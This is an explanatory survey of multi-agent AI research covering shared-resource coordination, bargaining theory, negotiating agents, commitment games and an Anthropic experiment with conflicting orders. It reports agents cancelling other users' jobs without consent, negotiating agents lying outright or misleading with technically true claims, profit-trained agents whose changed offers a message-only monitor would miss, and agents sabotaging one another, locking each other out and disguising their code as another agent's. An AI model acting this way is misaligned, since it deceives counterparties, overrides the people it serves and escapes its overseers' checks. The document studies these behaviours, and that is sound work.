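Agents on shared systems often work for different people. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares teams in which each user had a separate agent with a coordinator, a single agent that served all the users. The users' requests competed for a shared resource but left room for useful compromises, unlike the contradictory orders that Anthropic gave agents working on the same software. The table shows average results, as a percentage of the best possible outcome, for teams whose agents could message each other.

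| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget, 4 to 16 users | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Queue for adding code to a release, 4 users | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic calendar, 17 to 52 callers | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In a fourth environment, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams did.

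The teams failed in different ways. In one of the budget scenarios, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text a model produces), but the budget was 100 million. An equal split would have given each user 25 million, short of the 90 million that one user's two-stage job needed. An agent had to decide which jobs to drop, and larger teams were less likely to do so. As teams grew from four to sixteen agents, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

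Some agents took charge by cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent. The GPT and Qwen agents did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario. A developer who trained agents only to raise the group's score might therefore teach them to override other people's work.

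In the clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients by moving routine ones. Lack of information explains only part of the teams' failures. In scenarios where a patient's details arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end for 80 per cent of the urgent patients that Opus 5 teams missed. Opus 5 teams also did better when their agents couldn't message each other but could still read one another's notes in the patient records. They succeeded 81 per cent of the time, compared with 69.5 per cent in matched runs with messaging.

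In the group orders, messages often arrived too late to affect the order. The agent that placed the order had been sent the user's request in at least 94 per cent of runs, but the request reached its working context before it ordered in only 47 to 67 per cent. The messaging software was partly at fault, because it let an agent check out while messages were still waiting.

A coordinator isn't always available, since users in different companies may not want to share an agent. Its performance can also drop as it serves more users. *Org-Agent* (2026) reports that a single agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a much older model, lost 4.6 points in a meeting-scheduling test for each additional user it served. A method designed for serving groups reduced the loss to 1.7 points per user.

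### Leaders, priorities and unread messages

Paliskara and colleagues tried several remedies, and most worked in only some environments. In the budget environment, teams always did better with a leader, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. When the leader was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams of four and eight beat even the coordinator, but teams of sixteen did not. The comparison favours the leader, because it was warned against equal shares, while the coordinator was told only to do its best for everyone.

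In the code queue, a leader without guidance made the results worse. The hardest scenario had four proposed changes that needed 130 minutes of testing in total, with 105 minutes left before the release. The best plan was to drop the least valuable change. The table shows the value each group added to the release, as a percentage of the value that plan would have added.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
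|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Team | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a leader but no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team with a written charter on how to set priorities | 81 | 58 |
| Team that knows the release manager's order of priority | 97 | 67 |
| The same, with a rule that the last in the order stands down | 83 | 95 |
| Team and leader that know the order | 45 | 67 |
| The same, with the leader dropping the last change at once | 95 | 96 |

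Each agent wants its own change in the release, but one has to give way. A stated order settles which one, much as a convention settles which side of the road to drive on. The order alone was enough for Opus 5. Sonnet 5 also needed the rule about standing down, but that rule lowered Opus 5's score. Most figures for teams that knew the order come from only four or five runs, so small differences may be due to chance. The coordinator had to infer the priorities, so its lower score doesn't show that a team is better than a coordinator.

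In the clinic, Paliskara and colleagues told agents to book urgent patients for the same day instead of offering alternatives, to act on information from other callers such as relatives, and to book before ending the call. The success rate rose from 71 to 95 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65 to 92 per cent for Sonnet 5. Both models did better with these instructions than coordinators did without them. Designers can write such instructions only for failures that someone has already seen.

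One experiment reran the failed group orders but blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. With Opus 5, 73.1 per cent of these reruns honoured the user's request, compared with 45.5 per cent of orders rerun with no change. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62.3 and 30.3 per cent. Forced reading therefore accounts for less than half of the Opus 5 recoveries and about half of those for Sonnet 5. Allowing only a leader to check out worked no better than a plain rerun. In the original runs, even agents with the request in context honoured it only 56 to 68 per cent of the time.

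Assigning roles made little difference in Anthropic's game-building experiment, and all the games were bad. Each swarm of 10 to 80 agents had twelve hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Some swarms received a list of teams to form, such as programmers and play testers, and others had one agent as chief executive.

The model made a much larger difference to how the agents worked together. As swarms grew, a smaller share of their pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) ended up in the game. In swarms of 80, agents running on Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but completed few of them, often because the changes conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5 shared files a fair amount and still completed most of their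 changes. A high completion rate can therefore mean that agents cooperate well or that they avoid each other. It is also a weak indicator of the quality of the result, since all the games were poor.

### When a group does better

Groups do better when the parts of a task don't depend on each other. In a search for security flaws, an agent that misses a flaw doesn't undo anyone else's discovery, so the group can succeed even if some agents fail, unlike in a stag hunt. Anthropic gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects and review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. The agents built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

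This swarm, running on Mythos Preview, found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or 9.9 per million. Independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code found 21 using 6.5 million tokens, or 3.2 per million. But the independent agents had instructions to focus on each project's core code, and about half of the swarm's findings came from outside it. Counting only the core code, the swarm found roughly 5 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic considers comparable to the independent agents' rate. Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets. The swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found, so the two methods together found more than either did alone.

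The experiment can't show how much the forum contributed, because the swarm also had more tokens and more freedom to choose where to look. Independent agents with the same freedom might have found many of the same flaws.

Teams lost most of their advantage when researchers equalised computation. The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute* describes a study that compared single agents with five kinds of team on two tests of multi-step reasoning. With equal computation, the single agent almost always did at least as well as the teams, which the researchers attribute to information lost each time one agent hands work to another. Teams did better when the input text was badly corrupted, because dividing it up helped them pick out what mattered. They also gained more when they ran on weaker models. The study covered only text-based reasoning, so teams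 might still do better at a long search through code, where agents can build and share tools.

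## Negotiation, private information and misreporting

Agents that share a goal have no reason to mislead one another, but agents that work for different owners often do. They may all want a deal, but each can gain by making the others think it needs the deal less than it does.

### The bargaining problem

A bargaining problem consists of the outcomes that two agents could agree on and each agent's outside option, the payoff it gets if they don't agree. Suppose a designer and a printer can earn $100 by doing a job together, and each sends an agent to negotiate the split. The designer has no other work, so its outside option is $0. The printer could earn $20 elsewhere. Any split that gives the printer between $20 and $100 is at least as good for both as no deal, so self-interest alone doesn't determine which one they agree on.

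In 1950 John Nash proposed choosing the outcome by four conditions. The agents waste nothing, agents in identical positions get the same, the units used to measure payoffs make no difference, and removing options that the agents wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the result. Only one rule satisfies all four: choose the outcome that maximises the product of the two agents' gains over their outside options. This outcome is the Nash bargaining solution. If the designer gets *x* dollars, the printer gains 80 − *x* over its outside option, and the product is

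*x* × (80 − *x*)

This is largest at *x* = 40, so the designer gets $40 and the printer $60. When the agents divide money, each gets its outside option plus half of what is left.

If the printer's agent falsely claims an outside option of $40, only $60 seems to be left to split, so the designer gets $30 and the printer gets $70. The lie earns the printer $10, or 50 cents for every dollar of exaggeration. A threat that worsened the designer's outside option would have a similar effect. If the designer's agent also lies, claiming an outside option of $50 while the printer's agent claims $60, the job no longer seems worth doing, and the agents walk away from a real gain of $80.

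### Hiding and inventing tasks

Rosenschein and Zlotkin's *Rules of Encounter* (1994) applied this approach to agents that divide up tasks. Each agent's outside option is to do all its own tasks alone, so an agent can change the division by lying about what its tasks are.

Suppose two couriers, Erin and Frank, work from the same depot. Both have parcels for the same two villages, one a 10 km round trip to the north and the other a 20 km round trip to the south. Working alone, each would drive 30 km. If one takes all the northern parcels and the other all the southern ones, they drive 30 km in total. A coin toss decides who goes north, so each expects to drive 15 km.

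Now Erin's agent invents a parcel for a farm beyond the northern village, which would lengthen the northern trip to 22 km. She would then seem to face 42 km if she worked alone. If Erin goes north and Frank goes south, she seems to save 20 km and he seems to save 10, a product of 200. If they swap, she seems to save 22 km and he seems to save 8, a product of 176. Under Nash's rule, Erin therefore always goes north. Since the farm parcel doesn't exist, she drives 10 km every day and Frank drives 20.

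An agent can also benefit from hiding some of its tasks. Like the printer that exaggerated its outside option, it then appears to need less help and can demand a smaller share of the work.

One remedy is to let the couriers agree only on a lottery in which the loser makes every delivery, with odds set by Nash's rule. If both are honest, each has an even chance of driving the full 30 km. If Erin invents the farm parcel, she seems to gain more, so under the rule she does the whole round 64 per cent of the time. She then expects to drive about 19 km instead of 15, and on the other days Frank looks for a parcel that doesn't exist. Hiding her parcels for one of the villages would also leave her worse off, because she would have to deliver them herself whenever Frank made the round.

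Under this kind of lottery, an agent never gains by inventing tasks in what Rosenschein and Zlotkin call concave domains. In such a domain, adding a task to a longer list never requires more extra work than adding it to a shorter list contained in the longer one. Deliveries on roads that never form a loop are an example. A delivery domain whose roads form loops may not be concave.

### The limits of truthful trading

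A mechanism is incentive compatible if each agent does best by reporting honestly when the others do too. The couriers' lottery comes close to this, but it is harder to achieve in buying and selling. Suppose a seller's minimum price and a buyer's maximum price are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each side knows only its own. If they traded whenever the buyer's maximum was above the seller's minimum, the average gain would be 1/6.

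Myerson and Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no mechanism can complete every worthwhile trade if it must also be incentive compatible, leave neither side with an expected loss, and run without outside money. The theorem applies whenever the possible values overlap, so that neither side can be sure a worthwhile trade exists. A buyer with a high value or a seller with a low cost will reveal it only if they keep enough of the gain. If the buyer's value and the seller's cost are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, inducing honesty while completing every worthwhile trade would require giving each side an average gain of 1/6, but trading produces an average of only 1/6 in total.

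Under the best workable mechanism in this example, the buyer and seller trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. An auction can achieve this: the buyer submits a bid, the seller submits an asking price, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. In one equilibrium, a buyer with value *v* bids 2*v*/3 + 1/12, and a seller with value *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4. A buyer who would pay up to 0.80 bids 0.62, and a seller who would accept 0.60 asks for 0.65, so they do not trade, although both could have gained. A trusted mediator could make the same adjustments for them, and both could then report their true values.

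Write *d* for the buyer's value minus the seller's. Positive differences have density 1 − *d*, so the average gain is

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from *d* = 1/4 to *d* = 1, which equals 9/64

This is about 84 per cent of the maximum possible gain of 1/6. A simpler mechanism offers both sides a fixed price of 1/2, which each can accept or reject. Neither side can gain by lying, whatever the other does, but the average gain falls to 1/8, or 75 per cent of the maximum.

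### Early negotiating agents

Negotiating programs learned to misreport before large language models were common. In *Deal or No Deal?* (2017), Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to divide books, hats and balls that each side valued differently. The agents earned a reward only for the value of what they got. Some learned to feign interest in an item worthless to them so they could later concede it.

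Meta's Cicero (2022) played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players make and break alliances through private conversations. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a language model coupled with a planning module. Cicero ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game in an online league. Meta tried to make it largely honest by training it to write messages that matched its planned moves, but critics later found games in which it had deceived its allies. An honest message can also become misleading a turn later if the agent changes its plan without telling anyone.

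### Do users of weaker models get worse deals?

Companies now let agents make real purchases. Liang and Xu (2026) report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* that Walmart uses agents from the company Pactum to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers. If stronger models bargain better, users of weaker ones may lose money without knowing it.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then traded without consulting them. In the real market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three other markets for comparison. In two of the four markets, it randomly assigned each participant an agent running either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

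For the same item, Opus sellers got $2.68 more on average than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. The median price was $12. People in the real market made about 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases each, so using Haiku instead of Opus would cost a participant roughly $14. Opus users also completed about two more deals each. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike from an Opus seller and $38 for it from a Haiku seller. These price estimates come from deals the agents chose to make, so they may partly reflect Opus's skill at finding good opportunities.

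The participants didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, which is consistent with chance.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that weaker models lost more as sellers than as buyers when negotiating with a stronger model. Nine older models negotiated over electronics, vehicles and property. Compared with negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1 was on both sides, weaker models paid 1 to 2 per cent more when buying from DeepSeek-R1 and received 7 to 14 per cent less when selling to it. With GPT-3.5 as the weaker model, this came to about $30,000 for a buyer and $200,000 for a seller on an average purchase of $1.4 million.

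Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer with private information about demand bargained with a seller over quantity and payment. The weakest tier of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, compared with 0.6 per cent for the middle tier and none for the strongest.

Capability did not determine who got the larger share when the models came from different companies. When the same model played both sides, the buyer got an average of 40 per cent of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50 per cent with Google's and 70 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen models. The strongest Qwen model kept only 27 per cent of the gain as a seller against other companies' models. A user who chooses a stronger model from the same family will probably get better deals, but general benchmark scores are little help in predicting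 how models from two different companies will divide the gain.

Instructions can matter too, depending on what they specify. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect once Anthropic accounted for aggressive sellers' higher initial asking prices. Liang and Xu told both agents how much each side would lose from delay, and these figures accounted for 90 per cent of the explainable variation in how the agents divided the gain. An owner can give its agent a false figure, so patience can be misreported just as an outside option can. In the experiment, both agents took the figures as given, whereas a real opponent might not believe them.

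### Losses without a skilled opponent

An agent can also lose money by failing to compare offers. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which customers' agents dealt with agents for restaurants and building contractors. When given the three best-matching businesses, some models came close to the best possible result for customers. But the models accepted the first proposal they received 60 to 100 per cent of the time and almost never accepted the third.

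Suppose three sellers each quote a price that is equally likely to be anything from $10 to $20. The first quote averages $15, while the cheapest of the three averages $12.50. An agent that accepts the first quote therefore loses $2.50 on average, about as much as a Haiku buyer lost to weaker bargaining, even if nobody lies. Sellers dealing with such an agent also gain more by replying quickly than by lowering their prices.

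When the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models still contacted only a few businesses. Some businesses also made false claims about their credentials and popularity. These claims had little effect on the strongest models but led several weaker ones to pay those businesses.

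### Private information that doesn't pay

If one side knows both values, theory predicts that it will take most of the gain. It could, for example, offer the other side a deal only slightly better than no deal and refuse to move. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, tested this with ten cheap groceries. In each of up to six rounds, both agents sent a message and a price. They traded at the midpoint as soon as the buyer's price reached the seller's. The buyer and seller ran on the same model. The table shows the buyer's average share of the possible gain, in per cent:

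| Model | Both know both values | Only the seller does | Only the buyer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 70 | 32 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 56 | 69 | 35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53 | 66 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 50 | 59 | 33 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56 | 58 | 35 |

In every case, the uninformed side did better. It seems to have opened with a demanding price because it didn't know what the other side could afford, and the informed side then moved towards that price. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports a similar pattern in negotiations over several issues at once. Agents correctly identified what the other side wanted but didn't use this to get better terms, and opening offers largely determined the results.

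The informed agents still tried to mislead. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, rated honesty on a scale from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helping the other side even against the agent's own interests), with 2 for withholding information without lying. Every model averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 when it was the only informed side, which mostly meant misleading claims that were technically true. Agents also lied outright, as when a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 overstated its lowest acceptable price by about a dollar.

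These results can't show whether honesty reduces a model's share of the gains. The same model played both sides and nearly every negotiation ended in a deal, so each model's average share had to be close to half, however honest it was. The few failed deals also don't illustrate the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem, because the ranges of the buyer's and seller's values never overlapped. For rice, the seller's value was always below $2.10 and the buyer's always above it, so both sides would always have gained from trading at a fixed price of $2.10, without revealing their values.

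### Training agents for profit

Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with a reward based only on its share of the gain. Training the buyer lowered the price by 45 per cent of the possible gain, and training the seller raised it by 35 or 47 per cent, depending on the training method. Honesty fell by 0.35 points in the trained buyers and by up to 0.72 points in the trained sellers. With one of the seller's training methods, the average price exceeded the most the untrained buyer should have paid, so the buyer lost money.

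Like the attackers that learned to beat a frozen Go program, the trained agent faced an opponent that never changed, so it may have learned to exploit one weak negotiator rather than to negotiate well in general. When the researchers trained both sides together, prices moved in the seller's favour and more negotiations failed, which reduced the total gain by up to 14 percentage points. In the example they print, the trained model's price offers became extreme but its messages stayed as bland as before, so a monitor that read only the messages would have missed the change.

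Training a model to maximize profit doesn't always make it a tougher negotiator. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models on examples of negotiations, which roughly doubled the models' share of the gain but led to fewer deals. After reinforcement learning, the number of deals recovered, but the models lost some of the extra share. The researchers attribute this to the reward, which did not distinguish between sensibly walking away and accepting a bad deal. A developer who wants a negotiator to refuse bad deals therefore has to reward it for refusing them.

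### Remedies

Truthful mechanisms remove the reason to lie, so they don't depend on the agents' honesty. A shopping platform could use a fixed price, or a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid. A bidder in this auction gains nothing by bidding below its true value, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. These rules also suit agents that bargain badly, since they only have to report one number. But someone has to run the mechanism and keep the reports private. And when one buyer faces one seller, some worthwhile trades won't happen even under the best mechanism. Owners may also reject a mechanism if they expect to do better by haggling.

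Spending limits prevent the worst losses if ordinary software enforces them. Zhu and colleagues gave buyers' agents budgets and told them to reject any higher price, but Qwen2.5-7B still exceeded the budget in 11.8 per cent of cases and GPT-3.5 in 6.3 per cent. A program that compares the price with the limit before releasing money would have blocked all these purchases. Liang and Xu similarly recommend automatic profit checks for weaker models. Such checks need a clear record of what each side has offered, which Bergemann and colleagues provided by separating binding offers from ordinary messages.

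A spending limit doesn't ensure a good price below it. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents with larger budgets bargained less, and the average discount differed by almost nine percentage points between budget levels. Some agents revealed their budgets when the seller asked, and then paid more than the listed retail price. An owner with $1,200 in the bank who wants a $1,000 laptop should therefore not give the agent $1,200 as its budget. The payment software can instead enforce a limit that the agent doesn't know. Bansal and colleagues mention a Google payment protocol that uses cryptographically signed mandates, which could carry such limits.

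Disclosure helps only if it covers the right facts. If buyers must reveal the most they would pay, sellers can charge exactly that. But if an agent must prove its claims about outside options, for example with a rival's written quote, it can no longer pass off a $20 alternative as a $40 one. Telling users which model represents them would warn them of a possible disadvantage, but showing them what similar items sold for would be more useful because they could judge the price itself.

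Human confirmation is a reasonable safeguard for large purchases. Anthropic left it out of Project Deal but said agents should not operate this way in the real world. One participant would have noticed immediately that his agent was buying the same snowboard he already owned. But participants couldn't tell good prices from bad ones even when they reviewed the deals afterwards, so asking them to approve each deal would probably have done little to narrow the gap between Opus and Haiku. Approval is also least practical for thousands of small negotiations, where agents save the most effort.

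### Is bluffing acceptable?

Defenders of tough negotiating agents can reply that people bluff too. In his 1968 essay *Is Business Bluffing Ethical?*, Albert Carr compared business to poker, where nobody expects an opponent to reveal a hand. Similarly, the American Bar Association's rules of conduct don't normally treat a lawyer's claim about what settlement a client would accept as a statement of material fact. If everyone knows that "I can't go below $500" is an opening position, it deceives nobody. An agent that always revealed its limit would also serve its owner badly.

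This is a good argument against requiring full disclosure, but it doesn't cover false statements about a product's condition or a rival's offer, which people also condemn in human sellers. The argument also assumes that both sides know the convention. The uninformed agents in *Used Car Salesbots?* scored 2.3 to 2.7 for credulity, where 2 means weighing claims critically and 3 means tending to trust them. A person who relies on such an agent may not know that the negotiation follows this convention. Human negotiators who lie also risk their reputations, whereas Anthropic notes that agents currently enter markets with no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to.

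An agent can also protect its owner without lying, by refusing to state its limit, making a low offer and walking away from a bad price. Withholding information like this would have scored 2 for honesty. The informed agents scored well below that, so they did more than withhold information. A rule that allows silence but forbids false statements would be easier to enforce for software than for people, because an agent's limit is normally written in its instructions. An auditor with access to them can compare that limit with what the agent told the other side.

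## Threats, commitments and escalation

When a negotiation fails, each side falls back on its outside option. Some disputes are more dangerous because both sides suffer damage if neither gives way. In these disputes, an agent can try to win by convincing the other that it will never back down.

### The game of chicken

Suppose two agents from different companies each have a job to run on the same database at the same time. Each can yield (use only half the database's capacity) or hold (go ahead at full speed). If both yield, they score 3 each. If only one yields, its job runs late and it scores 1, while the other scores 4. If both hold, the database crashes and both score 0.

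| | B yields | B holds |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A holds | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this chicken, after a dare in which two drivers head straight for each other and whoever swerves loses. Each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other, so it is an equilibrium for one to hold and the other to yield, but each prefers to be the one that holds.

In another equilibrium, both agents randomise. If B holds with probability *q*, A expects 3 − 2*q* from yielding and 4 − 4*q* from holding. These are equal when *q* is one half. Each agent then holds half the time, a quarter of encounters end in a crash, and each averages 2. They would each get 3 if both always yielded, but then either could gain by holding.

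Making the crash worse can help both agents. If each agent lost 4 points in a crash instead of scoring 0, each would hold only one time in six. One encounter in 36 would end in a crash, and the average score would rise to 2.67. Deterrence relies on this effect, and it works only if the agents become more careful as the stakes rise.

### Winning by commitment

A commitment is a binding promise or threat about one's future action. If A can prove that it will hold whatever B does, B gets 1 by yielding and 0 by holding, so B yields and A gets 4. Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) popularized the idea that a player can gain by giving up some of its own options.

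Announcing "I will hold" isn't enough, because B knows that A would still do better to yield if B held. A has to make yielding impossible or worse for itself than holding. For example, it could leave 2 points with a third party and forfeit them if it yields. Yielding would then earn A 1 if B yields and −1 if B holds, while holding would still earn it 4 and 0. A will now hold whatever B does, so B yields and A gets its deposit back. Any deposit above 1 point would work.

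A company can easily commit its software agent by publishing the agent's code or giving it no way to accept a worse offer. But a commitment works only if the other side sees it in time and believes it. If B has already committed itself or never reads A's message, A's commitment only guarantees the crash.

### The race to commit

Since the first agent to commit wins, both have a reason to hurry. Suppose each commits at a random moment in the first ten seconds, unless it has already received the other's commitment, and messages take one second to arrive. Both commit if their moments are less than a second apart, which happens 19 per cent of the time. Otherwise one scores 4 and the other 1. Overall, each averages about 2.

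An agent that instead committed at once would win unless the other happened to commit within the first second. It would score 4 nine times in ten, for an average of 3.6. But if both agents reason this way, both commit at once and score 0. Deciding whether to commit or wait is therefore an earlier game of chicken.

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo called this the commitment races problem and pointed out that it penalises careful thought. An agent that thinks for longer may work out that the other agent has committed, which gives it a reason to yield. It might therefore do better to commit before it understands the situation, even though hasty commitments are the most likely to be disastrous.

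### Extortion in a repeated game

An agent can also use a commitment to demand an unequal share of the gains from cooperation. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson showed that one player in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can enforce a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the other player does. In an extortion strategy, the relation is

π_A − *P* = χ(π_B − *P*)

Here π_A and π_B are the average payoffs of the extortioner and the other player, *P* is the payoff when both defect, and χ is a number above 1 that the extortioner chooses. With χ = 2, the extortioner gains twice as much from any cooperation as the other player does.

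Alice and Bob's prison terms show how this works. A player who stays silent serves one extra year but saves the other two years. Suppose Alice always confesses after a round in which Bob confessed, and stays silent 80 per cent of the time after a round in which he was silent. If Bob is silent in a fraction *c* of rounds, she is silent in 0.8*c* of them. Their average terms are then

Alice: 2 + 0.8*c* − 2*c* = 2 − 1.2*c*

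Bob: 2 + *c* − 1.6*c* = 2 − 0.6*c*

So Alice saves twice as much time as Bob, compared with the two years they would each serve if both always confessed.

| How often Bob stays silent | Alice's years per round | Bob's years per round |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Half the time | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Never | 2 | 2 |

If Bob tries only to shorten his own sentence, he will learn to stay silent every time. He then serves 1.4 years, while Alice serves less than the one year she would get if both were always silent. Alice's extortion strategy is fixed and Bob loses by adapting to it, whereas in the go example the attacker learned and the victim stayed fixed.

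Bob can refuse by confessing every time. This adds 0.6 years a round to his sentence but 1.2 to Alice's, so if she can change her strategy, she has a strong reason to offer better terms. Press and Dyson compared this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the proposal, leaving both with nothing. If neither Alice nor Bob adapts, they keep serving two years each a round. Two extortioners who use Alice's strategy against each other also end up serving two years each, because each stays silent only 80 per cent as often as the other and both rates shrink to zero.

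In a 2014 experiment, Christian Hilbe, Torsten Röhl and Manfred Milinski paired volunteers with computer programs that played either extortion strategies or generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than each person they played against, but less than the generous programs, because people withheld cooperation from the extortionate ones. An owner could similarly tell an agent to reject lopsided terms even when accepting would pay more in that round. This makes sense if the other side can notice and change, or if it will meet the same agent again. Against a program that can't change, refusal only costs both sides money.

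### Agents that read each other's code

Agents can escape a commitment race by making their commitments conditional, so that each binds itself to cooperate only if the other does. Two such commitments seem circular, because each depends on the other. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz resolved the circularity with what he called program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing an action.

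In the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob could both submit a program that stays silent if the other program's text is identical to its own, and otherwise confesses. Each then stays silent and serves one year. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program confesses and he serves at least two years. Neither gains by changing programs, so cooperation is an equilibrium even if they play only once. Tennenholtz proved that programs can make any feasible outcome an equilibrium if it gives each player at least what that player could secure if the others tried to punish them.

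Requiring identical text is fragile, since one extra space makes two programs different. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mismatch leads to the usual two years each. The result is worse in chicken, because a program that yields to an identical copy has to hold against every other program, or an opponent could exploit it. Two companies that both wanted to cooperate but formatted their code differently would therefore both hold and crash.

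Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more forgiving program in 2019. In the prisoner's dilemma, it might stay silent 5 per cent of the time without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another, until one of them stays silent without looking and all the others copy it. This takes 20 nested runs on average. A program that always confesses against it serves an average of 1.9 years, instead of the one year it would serve by cooperating.

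All of these schemes assume that each agent can read the code the other will run and predict from it what the other will do. With a language model, the readable code mostly sends text to a network with billions of parameters, and nobody can work out the network's behaviour by reading those parameters. Simulation would require access to the other company's model, which might also behave differently if it detected the simulation. An agent that reveals its code may also reveal the lowest price it would accept, and give an attacker a fixed target to train against.

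Program equilibrium doesn't end the race to commit either. Tennenholtz assumed that the players submit their programs at the same time. If one company can publish its program first, it can choose one that always holds, and the other company's best response is a program that yields.

### Making the crash less costly

If agents can't reliably avoid the worst outcome, their owners might at least make it less harmful. Suppose the two companies install software that stops both jobs just before the database crashes. When both agents hold, each company now loses time but no data, and scores 1 instead of 0.

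This could backfire. Against an agent that yields, holding now scores 4 and yielding scores 3, while either choice scores 1 against an agent that holds. Holding is never worse, so both agents may always hold. Each company would then score 1 every time, whereas it averaged 2 when a crash was a real danger and the agents randomised.

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a way to avoid this, called a safe Pareto improvement. The owners change their agents' instructions together, so that both owners do at least as well as under the original instructions, however the agents would have played. In the database example, the companies would install the software and also instruct their agents to treat a stopped job as if it were a crash worth 0. The game would look the same to the agents, so they should play it the same way. But whenever both agents hold, each company would gain a point. If this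 happens a quarter of the time, the average score rises from 2 to 2.25. The companies don't need to know how often it happens, or agree on who should yield.

The most important assumption is that agents play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. A language model that has read about the new software may not follow the instruction to treat a stopped job as a crash, and may become bolder. Each company must also be able to check the other's instructions. If one company secretly tells its agent the real scores, that agent can hold every time. Against an opponent that still randomises, it scores 2.5 on average and the other company scores 1.

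A related proposal, called a surrogate goal, applies the same idea to threats. An owner might instruct an agent to care as much about losing a dummy file as about losing real data. An extortioner could then threaten the dummy file instead, and carrying out the threat would do no real harm. The owner gains nothing if the extortioner doubts that the agent cares about the file. The owner could even lose if the agent gives in more easily than before, or if harmless threats are so easy to carry out that people make more of them.

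### Three agents with incompatible orders

These models specify the payoffs in advance. Anthropic's experiment with contradictory orders shows what agents do when they have only their instructions and discover that somebody else is in the way. Each of three agents had its own machine and an order to rewrite the same program, which ran on a fourth machine, in a different programming language. Anthropic based the experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. It ran 120 episodes of up to four hours for each model, with the same model controlling all three agents, and sorted the results into four categories:

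- force: one agent ended the dispute by taking away the others' access;
- passivity: all but one agent gave up;
- truce: all the agents agreed on a resolution, for example by standing down;
- not settled.

Agents from every model sabotaged the others' work while protecting their own. They shut down one another's programs and accounts, and some disguised their own code as another agent's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, the oldest models in the test, ended by force or were still unsettled after four hours. Anthropic attributes this to the two models repeatedly failing to consider that the other agents had goals too.

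Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98 per cent of its runs. Agents that made peace typically realised that the others were following different orders and meant no harm. They removed their hostile code, apologised in notes, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled the conflict within two hours in most of their runs.

The figure for Mythos 5 makes its conduct look better than it was, because it covers only how each run ended. Anthropic counted some runs as truces even though an agent had first locked the others out and only later restored their access. A company whose agent lost access to its own project for an hour would probably call the run a failure. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also use force more quickly.

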